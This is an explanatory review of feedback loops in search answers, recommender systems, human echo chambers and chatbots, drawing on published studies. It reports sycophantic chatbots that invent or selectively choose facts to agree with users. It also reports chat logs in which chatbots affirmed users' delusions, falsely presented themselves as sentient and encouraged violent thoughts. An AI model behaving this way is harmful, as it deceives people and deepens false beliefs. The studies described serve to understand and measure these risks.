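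One question was about the best current streamers on Twitch, a live video site. At first, some names appeared in all ten answers and others in only a few. After five rounds of replacing one page at a time, every name appeared in all of the answers or in none. One streamer had gone from half of the answers to all of them, while another who had appeared often was gone. When the researchers ran this question nine times, different names remained each time, so chance played a large part in which answer became fixed.

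Random drift of this kind also causes model collapse, but here it happened faster because each answer draws on about ten sources instead of a large training set. The models also cited their own articles more often than the original pages, even after adjustment for page quality. Druck and Smith attribute this to self-preference. Another possible reason is that an article written from an answer to the question addresses it more directly than an ordinary web page does, which a quality score might not fully capture.

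The study measured how much the range of answers narrowed. It left out factual questions, because repeated answers to a question with one correct answer should agree anyway, so its results cannot show whether accuracy fell. But agreement among repeated answers is a common measure of a model's confidence, and by that measure confidence rose sharply.

Random drift could also lock in one answer to a factual question, much as it can when a model trains on samples of its own answers. If 60% of the original pages are right, the model gives each answer as often as it appears in the pages, and the drift favours neither answer, then the model ends up always right in 60% of runs and always wrong in 40%. Its average accuracy across runs does not change, but someone who asks ten times now gets ten identical answers and no longer sees the disagreement that would have been a warning.

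Deployed search differs from these simulations in ways that probably slow the loop. In two of the three versions, the model always received its own articles, whether or not a search engine would have found them. In the third, a pool that started with ten pages would contain 30 generated articles by the last round, all by one model and about one question. On the real web, articles come from many models and people, and new human writing keeps arriving. Druck and Smith left this out because it would have added too many assumptions. They work for Graphite Growth, which has a tool for tracking prompts, and many of the questions they chose are product and brand comparisons that interest marketers. Their results are good evidence that a model can narrow its answers by reading its own articles, but they do not show how often search engines return enough of those articles for this to happen.

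## Recommender systems that learn from the clicks they cause

A recommender system chooses which videos, products or posts to show a person. It predicts what a user will like, shows the items with the highest predictions, records which ones the user clicks, and retrains on those records. This loop is more direct than the search loop, in which an article returned to the model only if someone published it and a search engine found it. The click records contain no responses to the items the system left out, which is another case of selective labels.

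### Two items

Suppose viewers like item A 50% of the time and item B 60% of the time, and click whenever they like the item shown. The system shows each item once, then always shows the one with the higher observed click rate, breaking ties at random.

| Result of the first two showings | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Click on A only | 0.2 | The system shows A for ever |
| Click on B only | 0.3 | The system shows B for ever |
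| No clicks | 0.2 | The first item to get a click wins for ever, which is A in 45% of cases |
| Clicks on both | 0.3 | The system switches between them for a while, then settles on one |

In the first case, B's observed rate is zero. A's observed rate will fall towards 50%, but it can't reach zero because A has already had a click, so the system never shows B again. If we include the cases with no clicks, the system settles on the worse item at least 29% of the time. After a thousand more showings, its estimate of A's click rate is accurate to within about 3 percentage points, but its estimate for B is still based on one viewer.

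### Exploration and its price

The remedy is exploration, which means sometimes showing an item that doesn't have the highest prediction in order to learn about it. The simplest method picks an item at random on, say, 10% of occasions. Once the system has learned that B is better, it still shows A 5% of the time and so loses half a click per hundred showings, compared with ten if it were stuck on A. Exploration loses more clicks in a large catalogue. If the average item appeals to only 5% of viewers, showing a random one instead of B on 10% of occasions loses 5.5 clicks per hundred showings, and the users who see the poor recommendations are worse off.

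Other methods explore more selectively. Thompson sampling draws a plausible click rate for each item from what the records allow, then shows the item with the highest draw. If it starts with every rate equally plausible, then after a click on A and none on B it shows B next with probability 1/6. While B goes untried, that probability approaches 1/4 as A's estimate settles at 50%. The upper confidence bound (UCB) method adds a bonus to each item's observed rate $\hat c_a$. One version ranks items by

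$$\hat c_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1+t\ln^2 t)}{T_a}},$$

where $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $T_a$ is the number of times the system has shown item $a$. The bonus is largest for items with few showings, so neither method abandons B after one failure.

### When tastes follow the recommendations

Exploration corrects a recommender's ignorance of users' tastes when those tastes are fixed. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied the case where recommendations change the tastes. They call a user's interests degenerate if those interests move arbitrarily far from where they began. Their main theorem gives conditions under which interest in an item that the system keeps showing goes to an extreme and stays there. The change at each step must be bounded, and once interest is high or low enough, the average change must move it further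 in that direction by at least some fixed amount.

In the simulation, one user chose among 100 items, and the system showed five at a time. If the user's interest in an item was $\mu$, the probability of a click was $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. Each click raised $\mu$ by a small amount $\delta$, and each showing without a click lowered it by $\delta$. At the largest $\delta$ tested, 0.01, an item that starts with a 73% chance of a click reaches about 82% after 100 showings, while one that starts at 27% falls to about 18%.

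Over 5,000 steps, a system given the user's exact current interests drove those interests to extremes faster than Thompson sampling or UCB did, and random recommendations did so slowest. All the systems except the random one quickly narrowed to about five items. Adding a little noise to the system with exact information sped up the drift, because it led to recommendations of items that the user would become attached to more quickly. More noise slowed it again. The best remedies were continued random exploration and a steady supply of new items. UCB kept interests from becoming extreme even when the supply grew only with the square root of time, whereas Thompson sampling needed as many new items at each step as it showed.

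The system can stay accurate in this loop while it changes users' interests. The most accurate predictor of interests was among the quickest to change them, and its predictions stayed accurate throughout. But the researchers assumed that interests drift this way instead of measuring the drift in real users. They also drew $\delta$ from a range that included negative values, for which clicks make the user tire of an item. They say that interest in every item runs to an extreme, but a negative $\delta$ pulls it back towards the middle.

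### Simulated crowds

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, assumed instead that tastes never change. Each of 100 simulated users picked one item per round, based on the item's place in the list and a nearly accurate idea of its value to them. An item in second place was 57% as attractive as the same item in first place. In one condition, the system trained once, after 50 rounds. In the other, it started after ten rounds and retrained every round on all the data so far, including choices its own recommendations had influenced.

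The researchers measured how much similar users' choices overlapped by dividing the number of items both users had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Because people with similar tastes should often choose the same things, the researchers compared this overlap with the overlap under ideal recommendations, based on each user's true tastes. When the system was trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then returned to it. When the system was trained repeatedly, overlap kept rising for every method except random recommendation, without a matching gain in the value users got from their choices. Users who got less value tended to be the ones whose choices had moved closest to those of similar users. In a preliminary test, weighting the records to account for the system's influence increased value and reduced the excess overlap.

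*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) describes a third simulation, which started with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, three recommendation methods produced lists, simulated users accepted films from them, and the methods retrained on the enlarged data. Recommendations became more concentrated on popular films, and fewer different films were recommended overall.

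The mechanism is simple arithmetic. If the data contain $D$ ratings and the system adds $K$ more, for films whose popularity exceeds the average in the data by $\theta$, that average rises by

$$\frac{K\theta}{D+K}.$$

The next recommendations start from this higher average. The argument assumes that $\theta$ stays positive, so it explains how a preference for popular films compounds but not where the preference comes from.

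Men had supplied 75% of the ratings. Over the 20 rounds, women's recorded tastes in film genres moved further from their starting point than men's did, and closer to the tastes of the original population. Only the records changed, not anyone's real taste. The simulated users accepted films according to their place in the list, regardless of whether they would enjoy them, so they could not reject a bad recommendation as a real viewer might. The ratings also came from MovieLens, a website that recommends films, so an earlier recommender had probably already shaped them, a problem Chaney and Stewart warn about in such data.

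### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Recommender systems don't cause every click on their recommendations. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat, but who might have searched for a hat anyway. Simple counts of clicks on recommendations put recommenders' share of a site's activity at roughly 10–30%, which probably overstates their effect.

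The same difficulty affects the popular claim that YouTube leads viewers towards ever more extreme videos. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the system's influence from the viewer's. They took the viewing histories of 125 real users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each user, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from the user's history. One account then watched the user's next 60 videos, while the other three followed recommendations. Of those three, one chose the top video in the sidebar, another a random video in the sidebar, and the third a random video on the homepage.

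The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users had. On a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, the baseline gap in the researchers' regression was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.016 for a random sidebar video. The gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers and small for centrists. The videos did not become more partisan as the accounts followed more recommendations.

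A second experiment tested how quickly the system would correct an outdated prediction. After watching 30 far-right videos, an account switched to watching videos from a centrist user's history. Far-right videos almost disappeared from its sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, though a few were still on its homepage after 90. Starting with 120 far-right videos instead of 30 didn't slow the change in the sidebar. Unlike the two-item system, this one kept receiving evidence that could overturn its estimate.

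The experiment ran in early 2023, so it could not test the algorithm that YouTube used before its 2019 changes. The real users in the comparison had chosen their videos while seeing YouTube's recommendations, so their histories don't show what they would have watched without a recommender. The results also may not apply to other sites. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports that TikTok's recommendations to automated accounts leaned Republican.

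### Experiments with people

Chaney and Stewart later joined a team that tested human viewers, who, unlike automated accounts, have opinions that can change. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants used a copy of the YouTube interface for about 23 minutes, watching videos on gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, they chose from four recommendations, either two or three of which shared that video's political slant.

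The slanted lists changed what people watched, raising the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowering the share that conservatives chose by 12. Attitudes hardly moved, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates, both in the same experiment.

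A longer experiment on Facebook had a similar result. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 American users for three months around the 2020 election. For half of them, Facebook moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed. Like-minded sources made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. The users also became more likely to react to or comment on the like-minded posts they did see, and a system that learns from engagement would tend to respond by showing more of them.

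Both studies are stronger evidence about short-term effects than about the loop as a whole. Reducing the Facebook users' exposure for three months might not reverse the effects of years of exposure before the experiment.

An experiment on X in 2023 suggests that this objection matters. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users, nearly 5,000 according to Bocconi University, to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no such effect.

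The accounts that people follow may explain the difference. According to Nature Asia, the algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts, and users on it were more likely to follow conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so the algorithm can still influence what people see after they stop using it. However, Gauthier and his co-authors found no detectable effect on which party people supported. A loop that amplified each user's own taste should also push liberals to the left, so it would not explain an average shift to the right.

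Ranking can also affect feelings within days. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, they moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. Northeastern Global News reports that feelings towards the other party cooled by about 2 points on a 100-point scale when the posts were moved up, and warmed by about 2 points when they were moved down. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking methods with 9,386 users recruited in 2024. According to its full title, polarization fell without a loss of engagement.

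These experiments show that ranking changes what people see and sometimes what they think. None of them compared a system that retrains on its own clicks with an otherwise identical one that does not, which would isolate the effect of the feedback loop. So far, that comparison has come from simulations such as the one with 100 users.

### How far the analogy with a self-trained model goes

A recommender and a model that trains on its own answers both learn from records that their earlier choices selected. Both can strengthen an early preference without testing the alternatives, as the two-item system does with A. But unlike a pseudo-label, which the model produces itself, a click comes from a person, who may also follow a link from another website, search for something new or ignore the list. YouTube's sidebar changed within about 30 videos because viewers can supply this kind of evidence.

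A recommender can also change what it predicts. A viewer may come to like what the system keeps showing, so a prediction that was wrong at first can become right, whereas a bridge's opening date stays the same however often a model gets it wrong. Engineers usually judge a recommender by clicks or viewing time, not by whether the content it recommends is true. If it predicts that 30% of viewers will click on a video that gives the wrong date for the bridge, and 30% do, its prediction is perfectly calibrated.

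## Echo chambers among people and between people and chatbots

A recommender affects which claims people see, but people also decide whom to believe. A group can form a closed feedback loop through those decisions alone. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users can form a similar loop with one person.

### Missing voices and distrusted voices

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of closed group. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear other voices. Those who get their news from friends, for example, may never hear some arguments, because they chose their friends for company and not for news coverage. In an echo chamber, people hear other voices but have already learned to distrust them, because the beliefs that unite the group include reasons to think outsiders are dishonest or unreliable.

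A bubble can make its members overconfident even if nobody in it copies anyone else. Suppose someone who believes in the Paleo diet chooses advisers because they believe in it too. Each adviser may have reached that view independently, but their agreement is hardly evidence for the diet, since anyone who disagreed would not have been chosen. In persuasion bias, by contrast, people count the same report again each time they hear it.

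Exposure to outsiders can correct a bubble. If a member is 60% sure of a claim and thinks outsiders are right 65% of the time, then by Bayes' rule one outsider's denial lowers her confidence to 45%.

The same denial can strengthen an echo chamber. If its leaders have warned that outsiders will deny the claim whether or not it is true, a denial carries no information. If members also believe that outsiders are hiding the truth, they may put the probability of a denial at 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. Each denial multiplies the odds of the claim by 1.5, so one denial raises a member's confidence from 60% to 69%. The denial also fulfils the leaders' prediction, which gives members a reason to trust them more. Nguyen takes this mechanism from the philosopher Endre Begby, who calls it evidential pre-emption.

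Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child trafficking ring in a pizza restaurant. Edgar Welch, a member of the online forum that spread it, entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and gave himself up to the police. Other members concluded that he was a paid actor and that the conspiracy must be powerful.

Evidence that people see news from across the political spectrum therefore counts against bubbles but not against echo chambers. The feed experiments on Facebook and X have a similar limit, because they changed what people saw but did not directly change whom they trusted.

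In a machine loop, missing records are the equivalent of a bubble, and a lender can fill the gap by making a few trial loans. A system that rates its sources by how often they agree with it is the equivalent of an echo chamber. If the model that dates the bridge to 1931 rated sources this way, each archive record that gave 1932 would lower the archive's rating further. Before more records could help, engineers would have to rate the archive on questions whose answers they could check some other way.

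Nguyen's remedy for people also starts with trust. Derek Black grew up in a neo-Nazi family and became a white nationalist radio host as a teenager. At college, a Jewish student named Matthew Stevenson invited him to Shabbat dinners and slowly earned his trust, and Black later renounced the movement. This is a single case, and Nguyen does not say how to build such trust reliably.

### Closed groups that happen to be right

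The main objection in the later literature is that the fault lies in unreliable sources rather than in closure. Jennifer Lackey argues in *Echo chambers, fake news, and social epistemology* (2021) that someone who relies on one news channel goes wrong because that channel is unreliable, not because it is the only one. A closed group built around reliable sources could protect its members from misleading claims.

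Some philosophers also defend the way people in echo chambers distribute trust. Napolitano's encyclopedia entry *Echo Chambers* summarises arguments by Begby, Regina Rini and Neil Levy that it can be rational to give more credit to people who share one's values, because one already believes they are right about important questions. Their agreement on a new question then supports both the answer and their reliability, while disagreement makes outsiders look less reliable. Napolitano notes that this defence seems to need contentious assumptions about the extent to which rationality can be subjective.

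Sheeks (2022) replies in *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* that a bubble may be reliable, but its members cannot rationally believe that it is, so they should try to leave it. This reply fits machine loops well. A model whose initial preferences are mostly right can improve by reinforcing them, but its growing agreement with itself would look the same if they were wrong.

Pollock (2024), in *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance*, doubts that exposure to outside views is enough to burst a bubble. Members share background assumptions that help them understand one another, so they may misread an outsider who lacks them. On this view, people can widen their bubble but never escape it entirely.

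### A chatbot that reports what the user wants to hear

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users. It can arise when developers train a model on human ratings, because people often rate answers that agree with them highly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated a user who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule to test whether sycophancy could mislead even a careful reasoner.

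Their example is whether vaccines are safe, and in the model they are. The user starts at 50% and gets all her evidence from the chatbot. Each round has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two new facts. Each favours safety with probability 0.6 and danger with probability 0.4. If vaccines were dangerous, these probabilities would be reversed.
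3. It reports one fact to her.
4. She updates her belief.

An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic one gives whichever report will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion she has just stated about vaccines, whichever side that opinion takes, and invents the report if necessary. The parameter $\pi$ is the probability that a given response is sycophantic.

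The user trusts the chatbot and treats every report as a true fact chosen at random. A report of danger therefore multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a report of safety divides those odds by 1.5. Once she has seen twelve more reports of danger than of safety, she is over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous.

If the chatbot is always sycophantic, its reports reflect only her own opinion. When she is 70% sure of danger, 70% of the reports indicate danger, and when she is 90% sure, 90% do. She applies Bayes' rule correctly, but her assumption about where the reports come from is false, so she treats her own opinion as new evidence about the world.

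Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of $\pi$ and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. With a fully sycophantic chatbot, this happened in half the conversations. With an impartial one, it was very rare; the settings imply a rate below 0.8%. Even at $\pi=0.1$, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

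They also tested a chatbot that invented reports at random, regardless of what the user said. It misled her less often than sycophancy did at every level of $\pi$ above zero. If every report is random, her belief follows an ordinary random walk. The chance that she reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds is then about 23%, and the difference between that and 50% comes from the feedback.

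### When the chatbot can state only true facts

Preventing the chatbot from inventing reports reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose one headline says a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and another says a child had a severe allergic reaction to a vaccine. If the user says she has doubts about vaccines, a truthful but sycophantic chatbot tells her only about the child.

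The settings show how much this selection can do. When the user voices the false view, the chatbot can support it truthfully if at least one of its two facts points to danger, which has a probability of $1-0.6^2=0.64$. An impartial chatbot would support it only 40% of the time. When she voices the true view, the chatbot can support that with a probability of $1-0.4^2=0.84$. If $b$ is her current confidence in the falsehood and every response is sycophantic, the probability that the next report supports it is

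$$0.64\,b+0.16\,(1-b).$$

This passes one half when $b$ is about 0.71. Reports tend to move her belief back toward the truth when $b$ is below that value and further from it when $b$ is above. Three more reports of danger than of safety are enough to raise $b$ above 0.71.

If such conversations went on indefinitely, almost all users would become nearly certain of their belief, with about 85% believing the truth and 15% the falsehood. Checking whether a chatbot's statements are true cannot detect this bias, because it comes from what the chatbot leaves out.

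### When the user knows about sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knew how the chatbot worked but not how sycophantic it was. She started with every value of $\pi$ equally likely and updated her beliefs about $\pi$ and vaccines together, which greatly reduced the rate of false certainty. With a chatbot that could invent reports, the rate stayed significantly above the impartial baseline only for $\pi$ between 0.1 and 0.5. A more sycophantic chatbot agreed so often that she inferred it was sycophantic and learned to ignore it.

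A chatbot that made only true statements was harder to detect. It caused more false certainty in the informed user than a chatbot that could invent reports, and the rate of false certainty was significantly above the baseline at $\pi=0.2$ and above.

These remaining risks are small. If the user starts at even odds and her model of the chatbot is right, her odds in favour of a falsehood average 1 at every round, so they can reach 99 to 1 in at most one conversation in 99. That limit applies to the rate averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considered possible, so the rate at a particular level can be higher. The large effects in the simulation therefore depend on the user's mistaken trust, even though the paper's title refers to "ideal Bayesians". A small rate could still affect many people if a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

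Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, people should be too. However, the simulated user has no other source of information, whereas a real person can ask a doctor. But suspecting flattery doesn't always protect people. In chat transcripts that Chandra and colleagues cite, two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic, yet their delusions continued.

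### Many users and one model

The same kind of loop can connect a whole population through one model. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that language models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs in turn. When this makes a belief dominant and hard to change, they call it lock-in.

In their mathematical model, $N-1$ people and one AI estimate an unknown number. Everyone keeps taking noisy measurements of it. The people don't talk to one another, but the AI combines their beliefs and announces the result, which each person treats as independent evidence. Let $p$ be the precision an agent has gained from its own measurements and $q$ its precision after adding what it has heard from others. In each round,

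$$q_{\text{AI}}\leftarrow p_{\text{AI}}+\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}q_i,\qquad q_i\leftarrow p_i+\lambda_2\,q_{\text{AI}}.$$

Here $\lambda_1$ is the AI's trust in each person and $\lambda_2$ is each person's trust in the AI. A value of 1 means full trust, and 0.1 means giving a report a tenth of its stated weight.

Each piece of evidence the AI announces goes to all $N-1$ people and comes back from each of them, so one round trip multiplies its weight by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this product is below 1, the echoes die away and the estimates converge to the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially, while new measurements add precision only at a steady rate. At 1.1, a piece of evidence has 117 times its original weight after 50 round trips, and later measurements can no longer correct the early errors. Qiu and colleagues prove that the estimates never converge to the truth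 when the product is above 1. All 15 simulated runs at 1.1 settled on a false value, whereas runs at 0.9 approached the right one.

With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. That threshold seems low, but trust may fall as a group grows, since a poll of millions may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. The theorem also doesn't establish how wrong the group will be. "False" means any value other than the exact truth, so if many people took good measurements early on, the error could be tiny even as confidence grew without limit. People can also check facts elsewhere, and a model can learn from sources other than its users. Qiu and colleagues leave the effect of these outside sources as an open question.

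They also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an authority that read all their opinions and announced a summary, and the 100 people then revised their views. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions converged near one end of the scale.

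The simulation shows that such a loop can remove disagreement, but it is weak evidence about people. The prompts specified how much the simulated people should trust the authority, and one model played every part, which probably made agreement easier. The topics were matters of opinion, so the simulation could not measure accuracy.

### A loss of variety in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They reasoned that if models reinforce their users' ideas, variety in what users write should start to fall faster whenever a model trained on newer human data replaces an older one. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

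To measure variety, they arranged all the concepts in a tree $\mathcal{T}$, with related concepts on the same branch. For two concepts $u$ and $v$ drawn at random from the messages, let $\mathcal{T}_{uv}$ be the smallest branch that contains both. The score is

$$D=1-\frac{\ln\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|\mathcal{T}|/|\mathcal{T}_{uv}|\,\bigr]}{\ln|\mathcal{T}|},$$

where the bars denote the number of concepts. It is 1 if every pair is unrelated and 0 if every pair is identical.

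The trend in this score turned significantly downward at all three model switches that had enough data. The overall trends were less consistent. Variety in these value-related concepts fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

Changes in who used the website could explain some of this. To test this, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for identity, language and other factors. All six measures of variety fell after the switches, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure was not one of them. Users could also have moved to a rival company's chatbot, but rival releases did not coincide with these switches. The GPT-4 trend is harder to interpret because about four months of data are missing.

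The main score is also very sensitive to repeated messages. In a tree of 5 million concepts, if one pair in a thousand is identical and all the others are unrelated, the score falls from 1 to 0.45. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same text as many others, mostly from people running automated applications, but reworded templates could have remained. A simpler measure, the entropy of the topics, is less sensitive to repetition. It also turned downward at two of the switches, but it turned upward at the third, by an amount that was not significant.

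Another explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that a new model may refuse different requests or write in a different style, and either could change what users type next. An abrupt change on the day of a switch would then show that the new model affected its users, but not that it had learned from them. Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why the drops in variety occurred and call for randomised experiments. Less variety also doesn't necessarily mean more error, since people also come to agree when they correct their mistakes.

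### Experiments on human judgement

Interacting with biased AI systems made people's own judgements more biased in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). The effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with other people.

Glickman and Sharot give two reasons for the difference. AI systems tend to amplify the biases in human data, and people perceive AI differently from how they perceive other people. The Debrief reports that participants were less likely to follow the AI's answers when told the answers came from a person. This supports the part of the lock-in model that depends on trust. Interacting with accurate AI systems improved people's judgements, so the direction of the effect depended on the system's accuracy.

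Qiu and colleagues object that laboratory work on this kind of loop relies on artificial tasks, such as sorting images into two classes. A shift in such judgements is also much smaller than a lasting false belief about one's own life. In conversation, flattery can also increase trust in its source. According to the review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that sycophantic answers made people trust and depend on a model more, and less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. The simulation by Chandra and colleagues does not let flattery itself increase trust, so it may understate this part of the loop.

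### Chat logs from people who reported harm

A delusional spiral is a long exchange with a chatbot in which a person becomes increasingly sure of an outlandish belief. An accountant named Torres, who had no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues cite press reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, had documented almost 300 cases, and that serious cases had been linked to at least 14 deaths.

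*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. A language model labelled each message for 28 features, and the researchers checked a sample of 560 labels by hand. The model agreed with the researchers almost as closely as they agreed with one another (0.57 and 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

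More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% falsely presented the chatbot as sentient. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations continued for much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship, although deep involvement may lead to such messages as well as result from them.

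These figures describe severe cases and don't measure how common such cases are. The participants volunteered through a survey or came through the Human Line Project, and some had already appeared in news stories. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so every log in the study had the outcome they were studying. A few people wrote thousands of messages, so the percentages may mostly reflect the longest logs.

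The sample also has no comparison group. Chatbots might be just as sycophantic with people who never become deluded, in which case the 80% figure would not explain why these 19 people did. In the logs, chatbots affirm delusions that users had expressed, as in the sycophancy model. But some users may have already been developing a delusion when they started using the chatbot, and there is no way to tell from the logs what would have happened to them without it.

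## How to detect rising confidence and falling accuracy

People can learn only a limited amount by inspecting a model's outputs, because the outputs don't include the right answers. Chat logs have a similar but less basic gap, since they don't record what would have happened without the chatbot.

### What outputs alone cannot show

Suppose a model gives opening dates for 1,000 bridges, and 850 of the dates are right. Now suppose the model's outputs were the same, but some of the bridges had opened in different years, so that only 600 of the dates were right. Mean confidence, entropy, agreement among repeated samples and every other statistic computed from the outputs alone would be unchanged, so none of them can distinguish 85% accuracy from 60%.

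*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a limit on estimating a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabeled data. Without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy can be determined only if assumptions about how the data changed fully determine how the correct labels depend on the inputs. No single method therefore works for every kind of change.

In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) estimated the accuracy of classifiers by assuming that they are more likely to be right when they agree, and that at least one is wrong when their answers break a logical rule. The estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy on four real data sets.

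Estimating accuracy from agreement assumes that classifiers make independent errors, so shared errors can make the estimate too high. If two classifiers answer yes-or-no questions with the same accuracy $a$ and independent errors, they agree with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$. Agreement on 68% of questions then implies 80% accuracy, or 20% if both are worse than chance. But if both are wrong on the same quarter of the questions and independently right 80% of the time on the rest, they agree on 76% of questions. The formula then gives an accuracy of 86%, although each classifier is right only 60% of the time.

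A model can also learn to predict its own accuracy from labelled questions, but on unfamiliar topics it can remain confident in wrong answers. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to make this prediction before answering multiple-choice questions. On topics left out of the training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that untrained models stated. On unfamiliar medical topics, however, one model's trained confidence correlated more closely with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). Its confidence stayed high on many questions where it consistently chose the same wrong option. A closed loop makes answers more consistent, so it would probably raise this trained confidence too.

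Internal signals can still show that a model has changed since someone last checked it, but not whether it has improved. In experiments by He and colleagues, majority-vote training lowered entropy faster than training on correct answers did, and for a while accuracy also rose. Models that started with higher entropy collapsed sooner, so high entropy didn't indicate that a model was doing well either.

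### What each measurement can show

| Measurement | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | Outside labels for a random sample | General overconfidence | Poor ranking of right above wrong answers |
| Accuracy of the most confident answers | A larger labelled sample | Errors that users are likely to trust | Decline among the other answers |
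| Entropy and variety over rounds | Outputs and a checked starting point | Narrowing | Whether right or wrong answers are disappearing |
| Training reward beside checked accuracy | Labels for some problems | A reward that has stopped tracking correctness | Failures on other kinds of problem |
| Response to repeated reports | Paired prompts, one with a copy and one with new evidence | Double counting | False beliefs with other causes |
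| Share of inputs that descend from the system | Provenance records | How closed the loop is | Whether the inputs are true |

Measuring accuracy among the most confident answers requires a larger labelled sample, because only some of the questions fall in that group. In Sumit and colleagues' five-round trivia loop, the most confident fifth contained 120 questions. If the results before and after the loop came from separate samples of that size, the fall in accuracy would be about 1.4 standard errors. Average precision, which uses all 600 questions, showed the decline more reliably.

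Falling entropy can give early warning of collapse. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) repeatedly trained small models on generated children's stories. The alarm was usually a fall in entropy to below half its starting value. Zhang counted a model as collapsed when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, reached five times its best value and did not recover. The alarm preceded collapse in all five runs, by a median of two generations.

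The same threshold worked less well with GPT-2, a larger model. Entropy started to fall before any visible harm, dropping from 3.48 to 2.64 over two generations while perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0. But entropy passed the halfway mark only in generation 4, when perplexity had already risen to 50.1. In another run, which included 10% real text, the threshold would have raised a false alarm, because entropy passed the mark in generation 2 but later recovered, and perplexity ended slightly better than it began.

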